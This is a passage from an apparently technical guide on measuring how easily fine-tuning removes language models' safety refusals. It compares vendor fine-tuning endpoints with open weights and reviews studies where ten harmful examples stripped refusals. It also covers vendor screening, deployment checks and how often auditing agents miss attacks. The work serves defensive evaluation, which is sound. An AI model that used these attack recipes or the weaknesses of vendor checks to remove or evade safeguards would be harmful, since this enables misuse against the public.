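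The prompts must be independent. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in an older collection, AdvBench, asked for instructions for making the same kind of weapon. If an evaluator's 60 prompts are 20 requests in three wordings each, and the model treats all three wordings alike, then *n* is 20 and the limit is 14%. Running each of the 60 prompts ten times doesn't raise *n* to 600, either. Murphy and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the scores by prompt when they calculated their margins of error.

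Another question in the medical guide is how thorough the search for side effects was. For a model, this depends on how many of the compliant answers the judge recognises. If it recognises only 80% of them, the 95% upper limit on the compliance rate after finding none in 60 prompts rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

These limits apply only to one fine-tuned model and to prompts like those in the test. They bound the success of the attack that produced that model, but not the success of untried attacks.

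### Judge errors

A judge's mistakes can create a difference between two equally harmful models. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of compliant answers that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as compliant. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It nevertheless reports 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first model, against 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

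Chouldechova and colleagues leave fine-tuning attacks out of their analysis, but the formula applies to any two sets of answers. Fine-tuning can change a model's style as well as its willingness to comply, and the new style may make the judge more or less accurate. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each altered model, without knowing which test each answer came from. With estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR, the evaluator can correct the reported rate by subtracting FPR and dividing the result by TPR − FPR.

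Changing the judge can change the score as much as a defence does. StrongREJECT comes with two judges, a large model that follows written instructions and a small one trained to imitate its scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks, Hossain and colleagues report an average score of 0.85 with the first and 0.76 with the second. Someone who used one judge for the vendor's API and the other for the open weights could mistake that difference for an effect of the type of access.

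### Repeated runs and the best of many

A margin of error calculated from a set of prompts applies only to the model that answered them. Training the same model again on the same data with a different random seed can give a different result, so an evaluator should repeat the most important training recipes, ideally at least five times, and report every score. If a fine-tuning API doesn't let customers set the seed, submitting the same job again may still reveal some of this variation.

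An evaluator who picks the highest-scoring of many runs and reports its score on the same prompts tends to overstate that run's true compliance rate. If 40 fine-tuned models each comply with exactly 10% of harmful requests, some will score above 10% by luck on a test of 60 prompts, and some below. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will average about 19% on 60 prompts and about 14% on 330.

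The best run's score can exceed the true removability by luck, which would make the lower bound from the previous section too high. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best run on one set of prompts and scoring it on another. For example, they could use 60 of the StrongREJECT prompts for the search and the other 253 for the final score, then take the lower end of that score's confidence interval as the bound. Hossain and colleagues chose the best of up to 40 runs by the same StrongREJECT score that they reported, so their figures are probably a little high, though this kind of luck cannot explain a rise from near zero to above 0.8.

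Fresh prompts don't help if the search has found a weakness in the judge. The highest-scoring model from 40 runs may write in a style that the judge overrates. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their judge withstands an attacker who optimises against its score, so a second judge or human readers should also score the final answers.

### A record sheet for both kinds of test

The evaluator should fill in the same sheet for each test and fix the prompts, the judge and the utility limit before the first run.

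| Entry | Endpoint test | Weight-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and test dates; the vendor's statement of which model answered | Exact version of the weights |
| Prompts | Number and source; which ones chose the run and which scored it | Same prompts, same split |
| Answers | Attempts per prompt, randomness setting, system prompt, length limit | Same settings |
| Judge | Version, instructions, pass mark, error rates from a human check | Same judge, with a new human check |
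| Results before and after training | Refusal rate, attack success rate, average harmfulness, accuracy on questions with known answers, capability loss; margins of error for each | Same measurements |
| Filters | Number of answers that the vendor blocked or replaced | None, unless the evaluator added some |
| Training | Number of examples, passes over the data, settings the vendor allowed | Number of examples, steps, method, all settings |
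| Attempts | Files rejected, models blocked, runs that left refusals intact, runs over the utility limit, repeats of each recipe | Crashed runs, runs that left refusals intact, runs over the utility limit, repeats of each recipe |
| Cost | Fees, waiting time, staff hours and experience, for the best run and for the whole search | Processor hours and their rental price, staff hours and experience, for the best run and for the whole search |

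## Reading the finding that a few harmful examples are enough

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that ten harmful training examples were enough to remove most of a commercial model's refusals. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat through its weights. Both models are now obsolete, but people still cite the result when arguing about how easily safety training can be removed. Because the study covers both kinds of access, readers can easily mistake it for a comparison between them.

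### The 2023 experiment

The team assembled sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on each set for five epochs. They could set only the number of epochs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they adjusted all of Llama-2's weights.

The test used 330 other requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited, including malware, fraud and invasion of privacy. The judge, GPT-4, received the policy, the request and the answer, and rated the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

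| Harmfulness rate | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the endpoint | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, with the weights | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Ten examples did nearly all the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, for a fee of less than $0.20. The model's three results differ by roughly the margin of error for 330 prompts. A simple search for refusal phrases gave somewhat lower rates (77%, 80% and 91%), so the finding does not depend on GPT-4's judgement.

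The Llama-2 row is harder to interpret because the larger sets also meant more training updates. With batches of ten and five epochs, 10 examples give 5 updates, 50 give 25 and 100 give 50. The rise from 50.0% to 80.3% could come from the extra examples, the extra updates or both. The number of epochs made little difference with 100 examples, but it might still matter with ten.

As far as the researchers could tell, none of their files triggered OpenAI's safety checks. A stricter check could have blocked them, since the team's own GPT-4 judge gave every example in the 100-example set the highest harmfulness score. The endpoint result therefore depended on how OpenAI screened files in 2023 as well as on the model.

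### Why the gap does not measure access

With ten examples, the endpoint result is 39 points higher than the weight-level result. The difference in access cannot explain why the endpoint result is higher, because an endpoint result is a lower bound on what someone with the same model's weights could do. The Llama-2 figure comes from a different model, so it cannot tighten that bound, but it makes it unlikely that the weakness was specific to OpenAI's safety training or service.

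The two tests also differed in the model, the training method and perhaps the amount of training. For example, if OpenAI used batches of one, GPT-3.5 would have received fifty updates from five epochs on ten examples, while Llama-2 received five.

The number of training epochs changed which model had the higher harmfulness rate. In a second experiment, the team used a different kind of training file, also with ten examples. After three epochs, the harmfulness rate had risen from 0% to 54.2% on Llama-2 but only to 7.3% on GPT-3.5. After ten epochs, it was 68.2% on Llama-2 and 87.3% on GPT-3.5. An evaluator who had stopped at three epochs would have concluded that GPT-3.5's refusals were much harder to remove.

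The choice of test can change the figures by nearly as much as the gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama-2 model for five epochs on ten examples from Qi and colleagues' harmful data. They report an attack success rate of 85.2%, 35 points higher than Qi and colleagues' 50.0%, although both studies had the model's weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues used different test prompts and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top score.

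A vendor could also change the result by adding to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% after training on the harmful examples alone. They suggest that vendors could add such safety examples to every customer's file. An evaluator who didn't know about the addition might report 23.0% and underestimate how far the harmful examples alone would raise the rate. Someone with direct access to the weights would leave the safety examples out.

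### Erosion from harmless data

The same paper contains early evidence on the accident claim. The researchers trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. On GPT-3.5, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. On Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. These increases are much smaller than those caused by the harmful examples, but a public-facing service that complied with one harmful request in six would have a serious safety problem.

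Careless training settings made the damage worse. On Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. Longer training did not, and GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers after training on Alpaca fell from 31.8% at one epoch to 27.3% at three and 23.0% at five. The researchers suspect that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests, so the lower rate would not mean that its safety had recovered. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly, with a rate of 21.8% for 250 examples and 22.1% for 1,000.

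Harmless data can do at least as much damage as harmful data. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 endpoint after the company had tightened its screening. The filter blocked the harmful training sets but let harmless ones through, and training on those raised GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 on the five-point scale. The highest average Qi and colleagues found after harmless training was 2.47.

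Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to follow all sorts of instructions, so they may weaken refusals more than a narrow task would. The library's file of emails and one-word labels contains no long, helpful answers, so it may not take a model to 31.8%, but it could still weaken refusals. Someone who customises a model can check this with little effort by running the same harmful test requests before and after each job.

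### Llama 2 and GPT-4 in the same months

Other teams reached similar results at about the same time. Yang, Wang and colleagues adjusted all the weights of eight chat models from five organisations, using 100 harmful examples (*Shadow Alignment*, 2023). Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the version of Llama 2-Chat with 13 billion weights (*BadLlama*, 2023). Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did the same to the largest version on a single graphics processor (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

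The fourth team, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), had no access to the model's weights. For *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint, where they too could set only the number of epochs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training.

| Study | Model | Access | Harmful examples | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Cost |
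|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Weights | 100 | 0% → 99.5% | One processor-hour |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Weights | Not published | 1.0% → 97.9% | Under $200 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Weights | Not published | 5.0% → 99.4% | Under $200 |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Endpoint | 340 | 6.8% → 94.9% | Under $245 |

Each team used its own requests and its own definition of an answer, so differences of a few points between the rows mean little. The GPT-4 figure also comes from only 59 test requests, of which the altered model answered 56, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%.

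None of the models lost much general ability. Llama-2-13B-Chat's average over six ordinary tests went from 55.8 to 55.1. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2-Chat 70B went from 0.62 to 0.63 and GPT-4 from 0.820 to 0.813. However, the altered models' help with crime was imperfect. Gade and colleagues' model followed nearly every instruction, but a human rater placed its average answer between moderately and very helpful.

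Only two of these studies support the claim that a *few* examples are enough. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, Yang and colleagues found a 93.0% violation rate with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100 and 100% with 500. Zhan and colleagues found that about 30 examples took GPT-4 close to its full harmfulness, though more of its answers then included warnings. The other two teams withheld their training data to prevent misuse. Their results show that removal was cheap, but they might have used thousands of examples.

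Removing safety training was cheap compared with building a model. Gade and colleagues estimate that the computing time for pretraining Llama 2 13B would cost about $550,000 at the hourly rate they used, more than 2,700 times their own budget. The studies don't show that removal was cheaper with the weights than through an endpoint, although *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a policy paper from September 2026, cites them and describes removal as "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". They do support "irreversible", since no developer can recall a downloaded copy. But the budgets were under $200 with the weights and under $245 through the endpoint, and about $180 of the larger sum was for preparing the examples rather than for training. Qi and colleagues' cheapest job, at less than $0.20, also went through an endpoint.

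### What has changed since 2023

The endpoint results went out of date first. Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI what they had found, and the company began to filter some harmful training prompts. Their examples still passed the filter when they wrote their paper, but by December the GPT-4 endpoint was blocking other researchers' harmful training sets. Endpoints now have different settings and checks, and vendors have replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with far more capable models. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that studies of open-weight or older closed models "tell us little about the vulnerability of current closed-weight commercial models".

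The finding has held up better for models with downloadable weights. Murphy and colleagues report that as few as ten harmful examples can still remove refusal almost entirely. Their experiments on training settings used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Researchers who design defences now treat a ten-example attack as a standard test. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning and tests it by training Gemma and Llama models on ten harmful examples.

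Costs have fallen too. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods stripped the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes, for less than $0.50 of rented computing time, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Such a run can produce an adapter of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Once the first successful attacker shares that file, the effort it took to make matters much less. A budget that assumes every attacker must start from scratch will therefore overstate the protection in the weight-holder claim.

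The older results don't cover the strongest closed models of late 2026, whose developers may train refusals differently. They justify a strong suspicion that a small number of harmful examples would be enough for these models too, but an outsider would need the weights, or an endpoint with few restrictions, to find out how many.

### Why ten examples can be enough

The best-supported part of the explanation is that the model already has the knowledge it needs to comply with harmful requests. Five updates on ten examples could not teach Llama-2 how to carry out requests in 11 categories of misuse, so they could only change how readily it used what it had learned in pretraining. The stable scores on ordinary tests fit this account, as do the gpt-oss results and the *Deep Ignorance* models, which resisted retraining on a subject they had never learned.

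The model's existing knowledge explains why it has little to learn, but not why it stops refusing so quickly. One proposed reason is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. The ten example answers differ in most of their words, so much of what the model learns from them is specific to one request. But all ten make it more likely to begin with an answer instead of an apology, and their effects add up. Once the opening has changed, the rest of the reply tends to follow, because a language model continues the text it has begun.

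The direct evidence for this is Qi, Panda and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model. Other findings also support it. Zhan and colleagues noticed that most of GPT-4's refusals were the same short sentence, word for word. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of 16 models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, and conclude in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* that safety training may rely more on memorised sequences of tokens than on reasoning. Work on the opposite problem, models refusing harmless requests, offers indirect support. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the stock refusal sentence in safety-training data is a significant cause of these refusals, and that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

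The opening words cannot fully explain whether a model refuses, though. Yang and colleagues saw replies that began by objecting that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway. Developers can also train models to reason about a request before they answer, which may make refusal depend on more of the reply than its opening. The explanation based on opening words is fairly well supported for Llama 2 and similar models, but less certain for newer ones.

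There is strong evidence that training a model on a few harmful examples also changes how it responds on subjects the examples don't cover. Without this spread, so few examples would achieve little. Yang and colleagues tested their models on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and kept all three subjects out of the training data. The violation rates of 98.5% and 99.5% on the two Llama-2 models are for those unseen subjects. The training examples were all in English, yet the fine-tuned 13B model also answered 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from 19.5% and 19.0% before fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues found that the effect also spread to requests to breach copyright, which their training data did not cover.

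Fine-tuning on harmful examples does not weaken refusals equally for all requests. When Zhan and colleagues gave their altered GPT-4 sixteen more complex and potentially more dangerous requests, it refused six and answered ten directly, a much lower answer rate than on requests that resembled its training data. Fine-tuning on harmless data also has uneven effects. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it consistently made models lose more of their caution about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than about other subjects. If a single internal mechanism controlled every refusal, the losses should have been more even. Evaluators should therefore include test requests on subjects that are absent from the training file, and report a score for each subject as well as the average.

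Researchers can partly explain the spread by distinguishing between recognising that a request is harmful and acting on that recognition. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally while it writes a harmful answer. Fine-tuning may therefore leave the recognition intact but weaken its link to refusal. Many subjects share this link, so weakening it could affect refusals across them. The "refusal direction" inside a model is a candidate for the link.

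Peng and colleagues studied how the change happens during training. They shifted the weights of four open-weight chat models by growing amounts in random directions. Small shifts left refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance refusals collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. They call the region around the original weights where refusals hold a "safety basin". When they trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and saved a copy after each epoch, the copies moved steadily away from the original and ended up outside the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed inside.

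This describes what happens to the refusals more than it explains why so little training is needed. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, and a short step in the right direction may do more than a long one in any other. But a sudden collapse would matter a great deal to anyone testing through an endpoint. If a vendor had capped GPT-3.5's training at three epochs in Qi and colleagues' second experiment, testers could not have told from the score of 7.3% that two more epochs would raise it to 49.1%.

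## Finding out what the vendor's endpoint allows

Before interpreting an endpoint result, an evaluator should find out what the vendor allows at each stage of a job, including any cap on training. Vendors publish much of this, but they rarely disclose the thresholds that determine whether a job succeeds, and some of their pages are months out of date.

### Who can start a job, and on which models

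Many evaluators can no longer start fine-tuning jobs with OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, new customers lost the ability to start jobs on 7 May 2026, and organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027, but they can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

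OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. But the retirement list gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for nano and its fine-tuned versions, which leaves the other two.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own service and retires them on a different timetable. Under Microsoft's retirement schedule as of mid-2026, new customers could start training GPT-4.1 only until 14 October 2026, but existing customers can continue until at least April 2027. Some evaluators may therefore be able to fine-tune GPT-4.1 through Microsoft after OpenAI has stopped offering it. They would be testing Microsoft's checks, though, so the result would not support a claim about OpenAI's endpoint.

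Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 only for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. In May 2026, Microsoft described this option as generally available but "gated", which presumably means customers need approval.

Google offers the most recent models for fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, a month after announcing it for three slightly older models. Google released several Gemini 4 models that autumn, but the notes up to 23 November do not mention fine-tuning for any of them.

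Amazon used to offer fine-tuning of Claude through Bedrock, a platform run by its cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku, and no newer Claude model. But under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs once a model enters its "Legacy" stage. Claude 3 Haiku entered that stage on 10 March 2026 in the only region where Amazon offered fine-tuning for it, and Amazon withdrew the model there on 10 September. The same rules close nine of the 15 models on Amazon's list to new jobs, including all seven from Meta. The only language models still open to new jobs are four of Amazon's own.

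| Service | Closed models that customers can fine-tune in December 2026 | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, o4-mini | Existing customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning only | Customers with access to the gated service |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Customers generally |
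| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Pro | Customers generally |

None of these services offers fine-tuning of a current flagship, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon or a GPT-6 model. An agency that wants to buy a flagship would have to test an older or smaller related model, whose safeguards might be easier or harder to remove than the flagship's.

Permissions within the evaluator's own organisation can also prevent testing. On Microsoft's service, someone with the user role can train a model, but only someone with the owner role can deploy it. An evaluator with only the user role could pay for 40 training jobs and then be unable to send prompts to any of the resulting models.

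The vendor also knows whose account it is dealing with. If it relaxes its checks for an official evaluator, the test may reveal more about the model but no longer reproduces what an ordinary customer would face.

### Screening of the training file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If a file exceeds the permitted severity, the job fails, the customer isn't charged, and a message lists the types of harm. The sample message doesn't identify the harmful examples or their severity. The page refers to GPT-4o and GPT-4 rather than newer models, so an evaluator should confirm with Microsoft that it is still accurate.

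Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* mentions no safety check on the training data, but Google may still have one. An evaluator should write "not documented" in the report and ask the company.

Screening can greatly lower the best score available through the endpoint, but it cannot raise it. An evaluator who keeps softening a rejected file until the vendor accepts it tests a milder attack than planned, and a low score may reflect those edits. Evaluators should keep every version of the file with the date and the vendor's response.

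Only the vendor can say whether it added safety examples to a file after accepting it, as Qi and colleagues suggested vendors might. The evaluator should ask for a written statement that the vendor trained on the file as submitted.

Individual customers have reported that OpenAI rejected training files that had passed its public moderation tool, a classifier that anyone can run on a piece of text. These isolated reports don't show how often this happens. One possible reason is that OpenAI applies different classifiers or stricter thresholds to training data. Passing the public tool doesn't guarantee that a file will be accepted, so evaluators should allow time for rejections even when the data is harmless.

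OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples for a fine-tuning job. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals with exactly ten, although Microsoft says that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. Microsoft may be right about teaching a model a new task, but a vendor or buyer can't assume that a small job is safe.

### Training settings

Microsoft lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size, a learning-rate multiplier and the random seed. Google lets them set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. The two multipliers work differently, so an evaluator who used the same value on both services would run two very different tests. Google multiplies its own recommended rate, so the default value is 1. Microsoft multiplies the rate used in pretraining and suggests values between 0.02 and 0.2, so a value of 1 would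 be five times its suggested maximum.

Neither guide gives the underlying learning rate. The evaluator can tell that one run used twice the rate of another, but not what either rate was, so a team with the weights cannot reproduce either run exactly.

The number of updates, or steps, is easier to recover. Microsoft's default batch size is 0.2% of the number of examples, so a file of up to 500 examples would presumably train in batches of one. A hundred examples over five epochs would then produce 500 updates, compared with 50 in batches of ten. Google's customers cannot set the batch size, but Google labels each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) with its step number. An evaluator whose budget is stated in steps should record that number, because the number of epochs alone does not determine the number of steps.

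Microsoft and Google both train a small adapter, and Microsoft does this with LoRA. For its older Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud allowed adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Someone with the weights could use a larger adapter or adjust every weight. Like screening, these limits can lower the best available score but can't raise it.

Evaluators may also restrict themselves more than the vendor does. Google recommends keeping the default settings for the first tuning job because it chose them to give good answers on ordinary tasks. That is sensible for customers, but an evaluator who never changes the defaults has tested very little of what the endpoint allows. Evaluators can also leave training methods untested. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning, and lets customers continue training a model they have already tuned. A claim that no customer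 can remove the safeguards covers all of these options, so an evaluator who tried only supervised fine-tuning should limit the report's conclusion to that method.

Models that reason before answering need an extra control. Google recommends turning this "thinking" off, or down to its minimum, after supervised fine-tuning, because the training examples contain only final answers. But a model may rely on its reasoning to recognise that it should refuse. If the evaluator tests the original model with thinking on and the fine-tuned one with it off, part of any fall in refusals may come from turning thinking off. Testing the original model with thinking both on and off would show how much.

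### Evidence from the training run

Most vendors show the customer some measurements from the training run, which can help explain why an attack failed. Microsoft and Google both report the training loss and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. If the loss barely fell, the model did not learn the target responses, so its continued refusals are weak evidence that the safety training is robust. The evidence is much stronger if the model learned the training examples well but still refuses new harmful requests.

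OpenAI saves a checkpoint after every epoch and keeps the last three, and Microsoft also makes the last three available. The evaluator should score all of them on the same prompts. If the harmfulness score is still rising from one checkpoint to the next, the job probably ended too soon, and the final score is a poor guide to what longer training would do. A flat score is less conclusive, because a model can suddenly stop refusing, as happened in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

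### The deployment check

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail. The customer can see which categories failed. The guide doesn't give the thresholds, the test prompts or the number of prompts. Some of the category definitions are circular. For example, "advice" covers "Advice or guidance that violates our policies".

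An outsider cannot work out how often such a check makes mistakes, but more categories make false alarms more likely. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each of the 13 categories, and the errors were independent, about 12% of harmless models would fail at least one.

Microsoft's check simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same four types of harm as its data screening. It blocks models whose rate of harmful answers is above an "acceptable" level, which the page does not specify. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only whether the model was deployable, so an evaluator may be unable to find out later how close a model came to passing. The Google guide does not mention a safety test of the fine-tuned model.

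A model that passes one of these checks may still have lost many of its refusals. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on how well a check could work. The researchers built an AI agent that could examine the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning, then gave each job a risk score. They ran more than 1,400 audits on eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models. With the best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs.

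This was a research system, so the figure doesn't describe any vendor's check. But the agent had access to the data and both versions of the model, and it still missed 44% of the attacks. That is an average, and the rate may vary widely between kinds of attack, so an evaluator who tries only one kind could find the same check very strict or very lax.

A vendor could catch more attacks by lowering the threshold, but it would then block more paying customers. Suppose it receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the study, it would flag about six malicious jobs and 100 harmless ones. Blocking all of them automatically would annoy many customers for each attacker stopped, and reviewing them by hand would require staff. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate some missed attacks.

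The deployment check also distorts any average over the remaining models. It removes the models that gave the most harmful answers in the vendor's test, so those the evaluator can score are probably safer than the full set.

### Filters and monitoring after deployment

A fine-tuned model that passes the deployment check may still run behind content filters. Microsoft lets customers configure these filters, which are separate from the fixed thresholds in its fine-tuning checks. An evaluator should record the filter configuration and keep it the same for the original and fine-tuned models.

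Google Cloud customers can keep a log that should help them tell failed requests from refusals. The log, available since 30 October 2026, records the model's name, the number of tokens and any error code for each request to a Gemini model. It contains no prompts or answers, so the evaluator has to match it with their own records.

The system prompt can affect the score too. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned chat model may not perform as expected unless the customer uses the same system prompt as in training. Testing with a different prompt could make a successful attack look weaker than it was.

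A vendor's monitoring can end a test early. In November 2026, Google introduced anonymous labels that let businesses with many users show which user broke the rules. Google says the labels help prevent enforcement against an entire cloud project. An evaluator who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from an agency's main project could presumably put the agency's other work there at risk. Getting the vendor's written permission and using a separate project would be safer.

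### Changes between runs

A vendor can change its checks without changing the model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. OpenAI's deployment check blocked the model. The customer then retrained on an earlier dataset whose model had passed, using the same seed and settings, but the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop the problem from recurring, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

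This is one customer's account, and it doesn't establish what went wrong. The reply suggests a fault or change on OpenAI's side, but chance could produce the same pattern if a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a check samples 100 answers and allows up to five failures. A model that fails 5% of the time would pass about 62% of such checks, so two identical models would often get different results. Microsoft also warns that repeating a job with the same seed can, in rare cases, give a different result.

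An evaluator can detect some changes to the endpoint by submitting one harmless file as a reference job, with the same settings, at the start, middle and end of the test. If the vendor accepts the file in the first week and blocks it in the third, the evaluator should not pool attempts from the two weeks without asking what changed. Submitting the file repeatedly in one day gives some idea of how much the verdict varies by chance. The reference job won't reveal a change that affects only harmful files, so the evaluator should also repeat one of the planned attacks late in the test.

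The rules on availability also change. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) told existing customers that they could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September. The schedule from mid-2026 moved that date to April 2027. Evaluators should save a dated copy of each page they rely on. They should also confirm the important dates with the vendor, because a page can be out of date. Amazon's list, for example, still included Claude 3 Haiku after the model had closed to new fine-tuning jobs.

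### How to log a blocked job

When a vendor blocks a fine-tuning job, the evaluator learns about the vendor's controls but not about how easily the model's safety training can be removed. The evaluator needs to log these separately, recording the second as a missing value.

| Event | Endpoint claim | Removability with the weights | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor rejects the file | The control stopped this attempt | Missing, because no altered model exists | File version, date, categories named |
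| Job crashes | No result; run it again | No result | Error message, date |
| Vendor blocks the finished model | The control stopped this attempt | Missing, with a hint that refusals weakened | Failed categories, settings, training loss |
| Filter blocks some answers | The filter stopped those answers | Missing for those prompts | Number of answers, filter settings |
| Vendor closes the account | The control stopped the test at that point | Missing for every attempt not yet scored | Date, notice received, attempts lost |
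| Evaluator scores the model | The score counts | The score is a lower bound, if the model stays within the utility limit | All the usual measurements |

When the vendor rejects a file, training never starts, so the attempt provides no information about the model's safety training. When the vendor blocks a finished model, it has found that the model gives too many harmful answers, which suggests that the attack at least partly worked. Counting the block as evidence that the safety training is hard to remove would therefore be wrong, though the block doesn't prove the opposite, because the thresholds are secret and the check can make mistakes.

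If the evaluator enters zeros for blocked attempts, the results can wrongly suggest that trying to remove the model's refusals made it safer. In the coastguard example, the vendor stopped 22 of the 30 attempts, which left eight models to score. Suppose those eight had an average harmfulness score of 0.09. Adding 22 zeros would lower the average to 0.024, which is below the 0.04 that the model scored before any fine-tuning.

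A better report would give the result as a range. None of the eight scored models crossed the threshold of 0.30, but any of the 22 missing ones might have without the vendor's controls. The share of attacks that would have succeeded is therefore between 0% and 73%. The vendor may still have the four blocked models, so the evaluator could narrow the range by asking the vendor to run the same test prompts on them.

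Fine-tuning jobs that use harmless data need their own log. If the vendor blocks a model trained on old incident reports, the block might be a false alarm, or the training might have weakened the model's refusals. The coastguard would want to know which, because in the second case the same training on its own servers would produce an unsafe model with no deployment check to stop it.

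## Estimating how far the endpoint's limits change the result

An evaluator who knows exactly what a vendor rejected, fixed or blocked still has to judge how much those limits lowered the score. For example, a ministry with an endpoint score of 0.3 will want to know whether someone with the weights would more likely reach 0.4 or 0.9. Murphy and colleagues provide the most useful evidence. They attacked commercial models through endpoints, attacked two small open-weight models directly, and varied the training conditions separately. The vendor's limits matter a great deal for some models and very little for others.

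### High scores through restricted endpoints

The team ran its full set of attacks on seven closed models. To save money, it ran only a few of them on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Service | Models given the full set of attacks | Data screening at the time | General knowledge after the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
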